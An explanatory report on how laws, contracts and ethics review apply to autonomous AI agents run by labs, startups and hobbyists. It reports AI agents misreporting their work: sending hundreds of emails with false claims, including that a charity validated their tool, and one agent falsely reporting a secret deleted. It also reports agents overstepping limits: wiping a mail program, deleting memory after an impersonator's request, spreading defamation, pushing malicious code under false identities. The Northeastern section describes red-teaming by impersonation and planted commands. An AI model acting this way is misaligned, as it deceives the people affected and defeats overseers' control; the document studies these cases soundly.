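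In autumn 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty and, later, to create a popular daily puzzle game. Four Claude agents tried to promote the results by email. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that in two weeks they tried to send about 300 messages to charities and games journalists, and that most of these contained false statements. One charity, Heifer International, rejected the agents' poverty tool in separate replies to two agents. Over dozens of further emails, the agents came to claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide.

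The agents attempted to send about 300 emails, but only a few dozen reached anybody because the agents had made up most of the addresses. The organisers have corrected "sent" to "attempted to send" in the post, but the original wording still circulates.

Tekofsky found no plan to deceive in the agents' recorded reasoning about these emails, so monitoring only for stated intentions would have missed the false claims to charities. But a later review of 109,000 summaries of reasoning found 64 cases in which an agent said it would make something up and then did so.

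The organisers described the episode publicly on 21 November but left the agents free to write to strangers. On Christmas Day the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"*, used the project's public records to reconstruct what one of them did. Claude Opus 4.5 chose to thank Rob Pike, a creator of the programming language Go. It found his email address in the raw record of a code change on GitHub and sent him six paragraphs of praise. It had already written to two other well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum.

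Pike responded publicly with a string of obscenities and wrote that he couldn't remember being so angry. Van Rossum and another programmer, Dan Abramov, also complained. It's FOSS's *Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious* quotes an AI Village summary that refers to "hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers". That number is uncertain, because the sent folder of the agent that wrote to Pike held 59 messages at that point, though other agents were emailing people too.

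The next day, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, replied to Willison that the emails had probably wasted very little time, but that the change should have come when the agents first wrote to charities. He is probably right about the time, since a thank-you note takes seconds to delete. Willison's objection, however, is that no person had decided the note was worth sending. It is also odd that the organisers made the rule only after an agent sent a sincere compliment to a famous man, and not after the earlier false claims about a charity.

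By mid-2026 the project had gone further, requiring agents to get approval before messaging people who had not contacted them. Binksmith explains in *How the AI Village works* that agents submit the recipient and text, and the organisers approve the message only if it offers the recipient substantial value. The organisers introduced the system because agents often overestimated that value or did not consider it. Agents still need no approval to answer people who contact them or to write to outside AI agents. The rule depends on the agents obeying it, because their computers are unrestricted. Willison had already pointed out that an agent could open a free email account elsewhere.

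The two batches of email also show why more capable agents can be more of a nuisance. In the autumn, most of the false claims reached no one because they went to invented addresses. By December, an agent could find a real address for someone who had never given it out for that purpose, and keep working through several interrupted sessions until it had sent the message.

### A university lab with willing targets

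In February 2026, Shapira and colleagues at Northeastern University's Bau Lab set up six OpenClaw agents to find ways to make them fail. Each agent had its own rented virtual machine and email account. The agents and researchers communicated mainly through private servers on the chat service Discord. The researchers let the agents run any command and change any file in their workspace, including their own instructions. Twenty AI researchers then spent two weeks trying to trick, overload or manipulate the agents.

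The researchers often succeeded. One gave an agent called Ash a fictional password to keep secret, and later pressed it to delete the email that mentioned the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it wiped its own mail program instead. It reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website, and Ash's owner had to set up the mail again by hand. An agent called Jarvis refused a direct request for a social security number, then handed over the whole email containing it. In another test, a researcher changed their display name to match Ash's owner's and opened a new private chat. Ash accepted the name as proof of identity and deleted its memory and instruction files.

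Some failures took hardly any trickery. When a researcher asked two agents to respond to each other's messages, they kept replying for about an hour. An agent asked to monitor a file started two background programs with no stopping point. Ten emails with large attachments took down the mail server.

The agents also resisted many attempts to manipulate them. Ash refused to forge an email's sender, even when the researcher presented the request as a harmless exercise. In another test, an agent rejected more than 14 variations on a set of planted instructions and fake system commands.

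The design of the Northeastern study limited who could get hurt. The agents' first emails went to members of the lab, and the people who attacked the agents had volunteered. The bank details and social security number belonged to an invented owner. The real owners watched the chats and could overrule an agent or shut it down. University of Zurich researchers, by contrast, had tested AI-written arguments on Reddit users who didn't know about the experiment. A small lab could copy most of the Northeastern design with rented machines, new accounts and willing colleagues.

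Some of the effects still spread beyond the lab. Ash wrote about its week in a post on Moltbook, a public social network for AI agents, and named six lab members without their consent. People outside the lab later told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing a password. After the two weeks ended, a researcher impersonated Ash's owner and asked it to spread a defamatory story about a made-up person. Ash emailed the story to its whole contact list and to others. It also tried to post the story on Moltbook, and failed only because the site had suspended its account for an unrelated reason. The virtual machines did not prevent any of this, because the agents could still send email and publish. Restricting email to the participants' addresses and blocking Moltbook would have closed both routes.

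Shapira and colleagues did not try to estimate how often agents fail. They needed only one successful attempt to show that a weakness existed, and they did not record every failed attempt. They also ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people communicate directly with an agent, so an agent whose user followed that advice would face fewer attacks.

The study is even less informative about agents that nobody is attacking. The Northeastern agents rarely started anything themselves and tended to ask for detailed instructions, even when told to act alone. But MJ Rathbun, which ran on the same software, proposed code changes and published blog posts for days. The models, instructions and operators all differed, so it's hard to know which of them led the agents to behave differently.

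### Who paid and who noticed

In both cases that affected outsiders, work the operator avoided fell to people who had not agreed to take part. MJ Rathbun's operator described minimal supervision, with messages of five to ten words, while Shambaugh reviewed the code, wrote a public defence and dealt with reporters. Two people at Heifer International wrote separate replies to what was a single approach. Maintainers and charity staff are easy to burden in this way because their work requires them to read messages from strangers.

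Some recipients could find the operator much more easily than others. Each AI Village email named the project, linked to its website and warned that an AI had written it. Willison could therefore trace the Pike email within a day, and the organisers changed their instructions just as quickly. MJ Rathbun had a GitHub profile and a blog, but neither led to a person. An AI Village email also named the model, and some readers blamed Anthropic, which had nothing to do with the project. A useful label has to identify the operator, because the model's name can point people to the wrong organisation.

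Both operators were slow to act on what they could see. MJ Rathbun reported the angry reactions to its operator, who let it continue. The AI Village records everything its agents do, but the emails to charities went on for two weeks, and Binksmith admits that the organisers miss or don't look into a great deal of the agents' activity. AISI, by comparison, ended its runs within an hour of the first alert.

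### How thin the record is

These cases became known for reasons that have little to do with how serious they were. Shambaugh had a blog and the skill to investigate. Pike is famous, and Sage had published the records that let Willison explain what happened to Pike. The Northeastern researchers set out to write a paper about failures. A small museum that receives a false claim from an agent may just delete the email, and an agent that overloads a database may appear in the server's records only as a night of heavy traffic.

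Small operators also have little reason to report on themselves. The large AI companies disclosed many of their incidents in 2026 under pressure from reporters, victims and each other, but most small operators face no such pressure. Campus Technology's *U.S. AI Task Force Discusses Vendor Incident Reporting* (2026) describes talks in November about how AI developers and providers of critical infrastructure should share information on safety incidents. A doctoral student running an agent belongs to neither group. The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone, but somebody has to know about an incident and choose to report it.

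Not knowing how many agents were running is just as serious a problem. Tens of thousands of OpenClaw installations were exposed in March 2026, and an unknown number of others were running unseen. The handful of well-known incidents among them could mean that harm is rare or that hardly anyone reports it. Tekofsky calls the AI Village's results "existence proofs", and the other cases have the same limit. Each shows that something can happen, but not how often. The available evidence may even mislead readers about who is careless, because the AI Village opened its records to researchers while MJ Rathbun's operator deleted the server.

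## Which laws, contracts and campus rules already apply?

Small operators are already subject to laws against hacking, the terms of the websites and model providers they use, and often guidance from a university or funder. Most of these rules protect computer owners or the operator's own institution. A volunteer insulted by an agent, or a charity that has to answer an agent's emails, usually has no protection until something has gone wrong, and even then must first find the operator.

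### Computer misuse law in the United States

The main US law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), under which prosecutors can bring charges and victims can sue. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out what a victim who sues must prove in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, decided in August 2026. The defendant must have intentionally accessed a protected computer, without authorization or beyond its limits, and obtained information by doing so. The resulting losses must come to at least $5,000 within a year. The "protected" requirement excludes few computers, because it covers any computer used in interstate or foreign communication. The $5,000 threshold is harder to meet. Amazon could point to the many hours its employees had spent building tools to block an AI agent, but a museum whose only technician spends a day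 dealing with one would struggle to reach that sum.

Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), whether an agent's access is authorized depends largely on what barriers it passes. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) summarizes two cases. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the Ninth Circuit held that collecting data from public pages is not access "without authorization". In *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court held that people allowed to open a file don't violate the CFAA by using it for an improper purpose. The firm concludes that the law best protects data behind a technical barrier such as a login.

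A warning from a site's owner can also change whether access is authorized. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a case in which the company Power Ventures kept using Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter. The Ninth Circuit found the continued access unauthorized, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords with the company. A student whose agent reads public pages therefore faces little risk under the CFAA, but should stop the agent if a site's owner writes to object, which requires someone to check for such messages.

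### Which person does the accessing?

The August ruling concerned Comet, a web browser from the AI company Perplexity whose assistant can shop on a user's behalf. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store. Perplexity let users send it there anyway and chose not to have it identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025, and in March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stay out while the case continued.

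The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the judges took to mean a person or an organisation. However advanced the assistant is, they wrote, "it is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". They found that the user had accessed Amazon's computers, through a browser on the user's own machine, and that Perplexity had not, since its servers never contacted them directly. They also worried that a ruling for Amazon could expose ordinary users to prosecution for helping Perplexity. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that on 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block Perplexity and left the ruling in place.

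This helps companies that supply agents to other people more than it helps small operators, who are usually the user. If a doctoral student tells a browser agent to collect papers, then on the court's reasoning the student is accessing the site. If a lab writes its own program and runs it on a rented server, there is no separate user, and the lab's requests go straight to the site. A startup that runs agents on its own servers for customers is harder to classify, because the customers give the instructions but the startup's machines contact the site. Ropes & Gray warns that courts may treat such direct contact differently.

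In comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring the same claims against Perplexity's users if Perplexity is not responsible. He also expects courts to look harder at what suppliers do to help their users, and to hold a supplier responsible if it goes beyond a limit that is not yet clear.

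The judges did not rule on whether the access was authorized or on which costs count as a loss. They accepted that a developer with more control over its agent might be the one accessing a site, and that Perplexity might still be liable in tort (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence). They were reviewing only a temporary order, so the case continues in the district court. Courts in other parts of the country need not follow their decision.

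### When nobody asked for the break-in

Comet's users had asked the assistant to shop at Amazon, but nobody at AISI had asked an agent to attack a stranger's software project. Alston & Bird (2026), another law firm, notes that a human who knowingly exploited an unknown flaw to enter another organisation's systems would commit a crime, and that the question is harder when an agent does it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, also raise the possibility that the companies behind the July incidents could face CFAA claims.

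Intent is the difficulty in applying the CFAA to agents. Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit*, reports a general consensus that OpenAI and Anthropic probably did not violate the law, partly because no human decided to break in. He contrasts them with Robert Morris, who was convicted under the same law after his self-spreading program took down parts of the early internet in 1988. That program was not a person either, but Morris wrote and released it alone. A small operator who gives an agent a login and an open connection falls somewhere between these cases. Releasing a research agent is very different from releasing a worm, but the publicity of summer 2026 has made it harder for operators to claim that they could not have imagined a break-in.

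That matters more in a civil suit. According to the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*, victims would most likely sue for negligence and would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against foreseeable harm. Foreseeability gets easier to argue as such incidents become more frequent. The same reasoning would apply to a university lab, but a hobbyist may have too little money to be worth suing.

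British law also depends on what a person knew. Section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access that one knows to be unauthorised. Prosecutors don't have to show any financial loss. Section 3 extends to reckless acts that impair a computer, which might include swamping a website with requests, but the person must still know that the act is unauthorised. In the EU, a 2013 directive requires member states to punish intentional access without right when the intruder gets past a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor.

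Much of what small operators' agents have done involved no unauthorised access. MJ Rathbun attacked Scott Shambaugh from its own blog, and the AI Village sent emails from its own accounts. Shambaugh might have had a defamation claim against MJ Rathbun's operator, but the operator remained anonymous.

### Website terms

Contracts cover more of an agent's everyday conduct than laws do, because a site's owner can forbid things that are legal. The Ninth Circuit noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, points out that these terms address users who "use, allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", which describes a small operator fairly well.

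The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows a program to form a contract on someone's behalf even if no human reviewed what it did. An agent that ticks "I agree" while registering an account may therefore commit its operator to terms that nobody has read. GitHub deals with this by requiring a human to set up any automated account, accept the terms for it and take responsibility for its actions. MJ Rathbun's anonymous operator was therefore already responsible under GitHub's terms.

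After a breach, a site's owner can close the account or block the agent's address. This is cheap and requires no lawyer, but on a campus it can also cut off people who did nothing wrong. The owner can also sue for breach of contract or for trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property, in this case a server. Ropes & Gray reports that, after hiQ's success over public pages, the district court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent injunction.

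A small archive could bring a similar claim, but its legal fees would probably exceed what the outage cost it. It would also have to show that the operator had agreed to its terms, which is harder if the terms were only linked at the foot of a page. A robots.txt file is an even weaker basis for a claim because compliance is voluntary.

Goldman worries that if website terms became much stronger, people would have to research their permission to visit every service they use, and site owners would claim more control than they should have. The burden would be especially heavy for research agents, since a single literature review may take one to several hundred sites. Students won't read that many sets of terms, and an agent that reads them on a student's behalf may misread them.

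### Model providers and cloud hosts

The usage policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid hacking, spam and impersonation. These policies apply to an agent's actions as well as to what a person types. A provider that detects a violation can refuse the request or limit or close the account without going to court.

That makes the provider's policy the quickest of the existing rules to enforce, but it does little for the victim, who is not a party to the contract and can only complain. A banned operator can also switch to another provider, and MJ Rathbun's operator was already using several companies' models. Many downloadable models come under the MIT licence, which does not restrict how people use them.

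Many agents run on servers rented from a cloud host, and a victim can often identify the host even when the operator is unknown. Each request to a website comes from an internet address, and public records show which company holds that address. The large cloud companies ban bulk unsolicited email and attacks on other systems. They accept complaints from outsiders and can suspend a customer's machine. If an unknown agent is overloading a small site, a complaint to the host is probably the owner's best available remedy. Complaints are much less useful against an agent on a home computer, because the address leads to a broadband company, which will rarely identify a customer without a court order.

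### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, but this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

A university group that builds an agent purely for its own scientific research can rely on Article 2(6), apparently even if the agent then works on the live internet. The exemption depends on what the system was built for, so it does not cover a scientist who uses an ordinary commercial agent. The Act's preamble confirms that other AI systems remain subject to the Act when people use them for research. A startup building a product can rely only on Article 2(8), which stops applying when real-world tests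 start. For an online agent, those tests plausibly start with the first run on live websites.

Losing the exemption adds few duties for most research agents, because the Act's heaviest duties apply to high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not to searching the literature. The relevant rule for most agents is Article 50. Since 2 August 2026, it has required anyone who provides a system meant to interact directly with people to make sure those people know it is an AI, unless this is obvious. A startup that builds an agent to email scientists would probably have to label the messages, as the AI Village did voluntarily. The Act would not require anyone to check whether the messages were true or worth sending.

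Hobbyists who use an AI system for purely personal, non-professional purposes have none of the duties that the Act places on users.

### US state laws on frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to publish safety information and report serious incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act is due to take effect in January 2027.

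California's law covers only developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. University labs are far below the computing threshold. As a rough calculation, if a rented chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, reaching 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million.

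Small operators almost always use a model that someone else has trained. Both statutes address catastrophic risks from the models themselves, so neither applies to an operator who only connects a finished model to a mailing list, however many people the agent emails.

### Guidance for researchers

Universities and funders come closest to telling operators what to do before a project starts, although most of what they publish is advice. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), which reached their fourth version in October, are non-binding. The Commission presents them as translating current expectations rather than adding new requirements. Researchers and their institutions remain accountable for their use of AI.

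The Commission acknowledges that AI systems can now plan and act with some autonomy, and wants researchers to consider what could go wrong and which safeguards are appropriate. The four principles at the start of the guidelines cover whether AI is the right tool, who is accountable, confidentiality and disclosure. A researcher could follow all four and still let an agent send 300 bad emails, though the accountability principle would establish who was responsible for them.

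The US Department of Energy gets much closer to the practical problem. The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety* is a guide for teams in the Genesis Mission, its programme for using AI in science. Before connecting an agent to data or tools, a team should be able to answer nine questions, which include:

- what the system can write, including any messages it can send to outsiders
- whether it combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out
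- which actions need a person's approval, and who that person is
- how the team will stop it and recover
- whom the team will contact if something goes wrong

The department also sets minimum rules. Teams should begin with read access and restrict the agent's network connections to the destinations it needs. A human has to approve any email, post or contact with an external service. The department also says that a prompt such as "never delete files" is not an access control, so other software has to enforce the limits. Under these rules, a person would have had to approve the thank-you note to Rob Pike before it was sent.

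After an incident, however, the department focuses on the institution. It says the team should stop the agent, revoke exposed credentials and preserve the evidence, then notify its own incident office and cybersecurity team, as well as its safety office if people or equipment were affected. It does not tell the team to warn the outsider whose server or inbox the agent reached, who may be the only person able to limit the damage, for instance by removing a malicious file.

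Stanford's *Responsible Agentic AI* has a similar stated aim, which is to keep the university's own "data, systems, and reputation safe". It recommends read-only access unless an agent needs more, human confirmation before the agent sends or publishes anything, and starting with small batches before large ones. The possible failures it lists include messages sent to the wrong audience and guidance based on policies that don't exist.

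These precautions would also protect outsiders, but mostly as a side effect. If an agent sends 10,000 scientists an accurate, polite but unwanted request, from the right account and with no confidential data, the person who confirms it might follow all of Stanford's advice without considering the people who have to read it. The scientists' best protection is Stanford's concern for its reputation, which helps them only if someone expects complaints.

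### Where the gaps are

Two further sets of rules can apply before a project starts. Data-protection law may restrict an agent that collects personal details, and human-subjects rules may require review if the project studies people. Many agent projects don't obviously do either. The student who wants a missing calibration file, for example, is studying soil sensors and only needs to contact the paper's author.

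The table compares three typical operators: a university group that uses a hosted model, a startup that sells an agent it runs on rented servers, and a hobbyist who runs a downloaded model at home.

| Operator | Before the project | During the project | After harm | Where nothing applies until harm is done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group | Campus and funder guidance; data-protection law if the agent will collect personal data; ethics review if the project studies people | Computer misuse law; website and library terms; the model provider's usage policy | Loss of accounts or library access; university discipline; civil claims; possible duties to report a data breach | The agent writes to strangers or edits public sites, and the project involves no human subjects or sensitive data |
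| Startup | Data-protection law; in the EU, a duty to design the agent so that people know it is an AI | Computer misuse law; website terms; the policies of its model provider and cloud host; contracts with customers | Suspension by the provider or host; claims for negligence or breach of contract; possible duties to report a data breach | The agent sends properly labelled messages that are false or unwanted, and nobody outside the company has reviewed the plan |
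| Hobbyist | No review, and usually no rules except the terms of any accounts the agent will use | Computer misuse law; website terms | Blocked accounts; civil claims or prosecution, if anyone can identify the operator | Nearly everything short of deliberate hacking, including posts about named people and heavy traffic to small sites |

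## Would an ethics committee review such a project, and would that help?

Most research agents would never come before an ethics committee, because these committees protect the people being studied, and few agent projects study people. Under US rules, the author who loses an hour to the soil-sensor student's agent is not a research subject. Committees do review projects whose agents recruit people or experiment on them. Review can help there if the researchers describe the plan honestly and the committee can refuse it.

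### How the Common Rule works

The Common Rule is a set of regulations on human-subjects research that many US federal departments share. It applies to research that a participating department conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). A university with a federal grant must therefore follow it on the funded project, and many universities apply similar rules to all their staff's research. A startup funded by investors usually has no such duty, and neither does a hobbyist. Exceptions include trials of new drugs and research in Maryland, where a state law covers all human-subjects research.

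Two definitions decide whether an IRB has anything to review. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge", which includes testing and evaluation. A human subject is a living person about whom an investigator does at least one of two things:

- learns something by intervening or interacting with the person, and then uses or studies it
- obtains, uses, studies or generates private information that identifies the person.

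Interaction includes any communication with a person, so a single email counts. But the definition also requires the investigator to be learning something *about* that person, and most agent projects don't meet that requirement.

A project with human subjects can be exempt, receive an expedited review, or go to the full board. Exempt research is free from most of the rule's requirements. It includes many surveys and interviews, as well as brief, harmless tasks, such as online games, that adults agree to in advance. Universities usually want their IRB office to confirm the exemption, and some exempt projects still need a limited check on privacy. Expedited review is for listed types of research with no more than minimal risk, meaning roughly the harm or discomfort of daily life or a routine examination. The board's chair or another experienced member can approve the project or ask for changes,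 but cannot reject it. All other projects go to a meeting of the full board, which has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. A majority of the members present must approve the project.

The rule was written for human investigators, "whether professional or student", and has no provision for software that makes contact on its own. Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that an agent cannot be morally responsible for its work, so the scientists who use it must oversee it and answer for it. On that view, an email from the agent counts as an email from its operator. Some campuses already work this way. NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* lists the uses of AI in human-subjects research that the IRB will review, starting with systems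 that interact with a participant.

### Three agents under the definitions

An agent that only reads papers has no human subjects, because it studies findings rather than people. Even a project that studies people through their public posts may need no review, because the rule protects information only if people can reasonably expect it to stay private. A project whose agent logs in to a patient database may need review, even if the names are removed. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that information falls outside the rule if the researcher can't readily work out whose it is. An agent that can search the web for matching details makes people easier to identify, and NC State's IRB warns that de-identifying data is much harder with AI.

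Whether an agent that emails software maintainers needs review depends on why it writes. If it reports a bug because the operator needs the program to work, the maintainer's reply is about the program, so the maintainer isn't a research subject. If the operator wants to know whether maintainers answer AI-written bug reports more slowly than human ones, the operator is learning about the maintainers by interacting with them, and an IRB should review the project. The maintainer may receive the same email and lose the same amount of time in both cases.

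The third agent recruits paid participants for a memory test. The participants are clearly human subjects, though the study may be exempt if the task is harmless and they agree to it beforehand. NC State does not let an AI tool obtain informed consent by itself unless the study is exempt or the IRB has waived consent. This precaution is sensible because staff at the AI Village had to stop the agents there from misleading recruits about ethics approval.

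Ethics review mostly doesn't cover people whom an agent bothers while doing its work. Sage, the nonprofit behind the AI Village, was studying how its agents behaved, so the charities and programmers they emailed were arguably not subjects. The Common Rule mentions bystanders in one place, where it requires institutions to have procedures for reporting unanticipated problems that involve "risks to subjects or others" once a project is under review. If the memory-test agent floods a forum with recruitment posts, the researchers may have to report it. But under the criteria for approving a project, an IRB weighs only the risks to subjects, and a project without subjects has no IRB to report to.

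Margaret Levi, a Stanford political scientist, goes further in Relias Media's *IRBs Are Reviewing Artificial Intelligence Research, Outside Expertise Needed*, saying that the law prohibits IRBs from considering a study's downstream consequences. The actual restriction covers only the possible long-range effects "of applying knowledge gained in the research", such as effects on public policy. If an agent sends a thousand unwanted emails, that is an effect of carrying out the research, not of applying its results. An IRB already reviewing a project can therefore ask who else the agent might contact, though it isn't required to.

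### The Linux patches

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu of the University of Minnesota tested whether a contributor could slip flawed code into the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. They sent the kernel's developers patches (proposed code changes) under false identities, according to a message on the developers' mailing list (Cook, 2021). Three patches contained bugs, according to a statement from the security conference that had accepted the resulting paper (IEEE S&P, 2021). The developers accepted none of the three.

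The IRB did not learn of the experiment until it was over. When people objected in November 2020, the conference's chairs asked Wu and Lu to clarify matters with the university. The IRB determined that the study was not human-subjects research, and the conference kept the paper in its programme. The whole programme committee later investigated and concluded that the researchers had given the IRB too little detail about the experiment. The chairs also admitted that asking for a determination after the experiment had been a mistake.

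In April 2021, the same group sent the kernel developers more patches, from an unrelated project, and the developers banned the university from contributing. The University of Minnesota's *Statement from CS&E on Linux Kernel research* (2021) announced that the department had immediately suspended the work. Tom's Hardware's *Linux Foundation Issues Frosty Final Judgment in UMN Scandal* reports that the developers had to re-review 435 contributions associated with the university, most of them made in good faith. Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper and apologised for wasting the community's effort "without its knowledge or permission".

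The IRB's decision that this was not human-subjects research is more defensible than it looks, because it depends on what the researchers were studying. The maintainers were subjects if the study was about how they react to misleading patches, but only part of the process if it was about how code gets approved. The conference's own committee debated the point at length without settling it. In the comments on LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), one of the researchers who had first complained takes a stricter view, that any harmful effect on people who haven't consented is unethical, including wasting their time. The conference then made a more avoidable error by treating "not human-subjects research" as a reason to keep the paper, when it meant only that the IRB had no jurisdiction, not that the project was harmless.

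Before the experiment, a reviewer could have asked why it needed real maintainers. The conference committee later concluded that a simulated open-source project would have been at least as good scientifically, with much less potential for harm. Reviewers could usefully ask the same question about projects that use agents. AISI's Mythos 5 agent also used false identities to push malicious code on a real project, and AISI later studied that behaviour in simulation.

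A similar project went much better with a little preparation. *A Context-Sensitive, Outlier-Based Static Analysis to Find Kernel Race Conditions* (2024) describes how researchers sent the kernel's developers fixes for 32 issues and reported whether the developers accepted them. The researchers' faculty ethics committee waived review because they would not deceive anyone. They also followed the community's guidelines, under which developers agree to receive good-faith contributions. The current version, the Linux kernel documentation's *Researcher Guidelines*, allows research on public code and messages but requires researchers to get each developer's explicit agreement before experimenting on that developer. An operator can read the page in a few minutes, and it addresses the maintainers' position more directly than the Common Rule does.

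### The Reddit comments

The University of Zurich's ethics committee, unlike Minnesota's, saw the researchers' plan in advance. The researchers wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, they posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that posed as ordinary users. The invented characters included a rape victim and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the target's age, sex, politics and other traits from their earlier posts. The forum banned undisclosed AI content, and nobody there knew about the experiment.

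The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024 as one of four related studies. It called this one exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But the committee's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead without following at least the advice on informing participants and complying with the rules. According to the forum's moderators, they also switched from general arguments to personalised ones without returning to the committee.

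The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in spring 2025, after it had ended. The moderators complained to the university, which at first replied that the project had produced important insights and that its risks were minimal. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. After the moderators went public, Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers agreed not to publish their results, and the committee promised stricter reviews, including coordination with online communities before an experiment starts.

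The Zurich committee spotted the main problems a year before anyone complained, which is good evidence that a review can find them, but it couldn't make anyone act on them. In the US, an institutional review board (IRB) under the Common Rule can require changes or reject a study. The study would also have been hard to treat as exempt, because the exemption for harmless interventions excludes deception unless participants have agreed in advance to be misled. A US board could still have waived consent and approved the study.

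The reported switch to personalised arguments is a warning about agents in particular. A committee approves a plan, and under the Common Rule researchers must report changes to it before making them. People sometimes ignore this rule, but they at least know when they are changing the plan. An agent running unattended may decide to recruit on a different website, and no one would find out until somebody read the records.

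### Studies run by agents

An AI agent has run an experiment on people with an ethics committee's approval. *Closing the empirical loop* (Wehr, Rideaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a system, built by the Brisbane startup Explore Science, that proposed hypotheses, designed three psychology studies, analysed the data and wrote the papers. The first study collected responses online from 288 participants, and the other two reused the same data. A study took the system 17 hours on average, not counting data collection, and cost about $114 in model fees. Paying the participants cost about $4,500.

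Bellberry, an independent Australian ethics committee, approved the studies. The paper doesn't describe the application or state how long the review took. The approval covered two established cognitive tests and a questionnaire on mental imagery, and the agent had to develop its hypotheses around them. The participants saw a normal information page and consent form. Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online research, handled their identities, so the system never had access to them.

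The system could have launched the study with a single command to Prolific, but a person checked the settings and launched it by hand, and two researchers monitored participants' messages while the data came in. These precautions left the agent with considerable scientific freedom but almost no control over how participants were treated. Reviewers who later read its papers found overstated claims and statistical omissions, but Wehr and colleagues report no complaints from participants.

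This is encouraging, though the case was easy. The participants had volunteered and expected to take tests, and the agent had no reason to contact anyone else. Explore Science also had to find a committee itself. Many of its competitors would have less reason to look for one, except that scientific journals commonly ask for proof of ethics approval before publishing research on people.

### The Menlo Report

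The US Department of Homeland Security published the Menlo Report in 2012 to adapt research ethics to computing. It builds on the 1979 Belmont Report, which set out the principles behind the Common Rule: respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit) and justice. The Menlo Report keeps these three principles and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest, which includes being open about methods and accountable for what happens.

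Computing research often affects people through networks and machines, without the researcher ever meeting them. The report's most useful change for agents is therefore that it asks researchers to identify everyone their work might affect, including people who are "not the direct subjects of research". The IEEE committee used this passage to judge the Minnesota study. Its members couldn't agree on whether the maintainers were human subjects, but they had no doubt that the researchers had violated the autonomy of "secondary stakeholders".

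For the soil-sensor project, a Menlo-style assessment would be short, and nobody would need to decide whether the paper's author is a human subject. Those affected are the author, the library whose subscription the agent uses, and whoever runs the code repository. The student would have to consider how the agent might harm each of them and how to prevent it, for example by reading the email before it goes out.

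The Menlo Report is guidance, so it relies on other institutions to apply it. Some IRBs draw on it, and Rutgers' *AI in Human Subjects Research* lists it as a source for the university's advice on AI. Security conferences can also reject papers that ignore it. After the Minnesota affair, IEEE S&P created an ethics committee that can reject a paper even when an IRB has approved the work. But many operators never submit a paper, and a conference sees a study only after it is finished. *Program Chairs Comments on Ethics Review Process* (2021), from the computational linguistics conference NAACL, concludes that a programme committee is not the best group to review ethics and that the review belongs at the design stage.

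### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review starts earlier, when researchers apply for funding. Applicants to a participating grant programme write a short statement describing the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them. Staff sort the statements, and a panel of academics from several fields discusses the harder ones with the researchers. The programme doesn't release the money until the researchers have completed the process. Levi, who helped design the review, told Relias Media that staff and panelists must have expertise in the subject, competence in ethical judgment, or both.

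A 2021 evaluation by Michael Bernstein, Levi and colleagues covers the panel's first year, when it worked with a large AI grant programme at Stanford. The panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones, and asked for further discussion of all six large-grant proposals and ten of the others. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 15 (58%) thought the process had influenced the design of their project, and all 26 were willing to go through it again.

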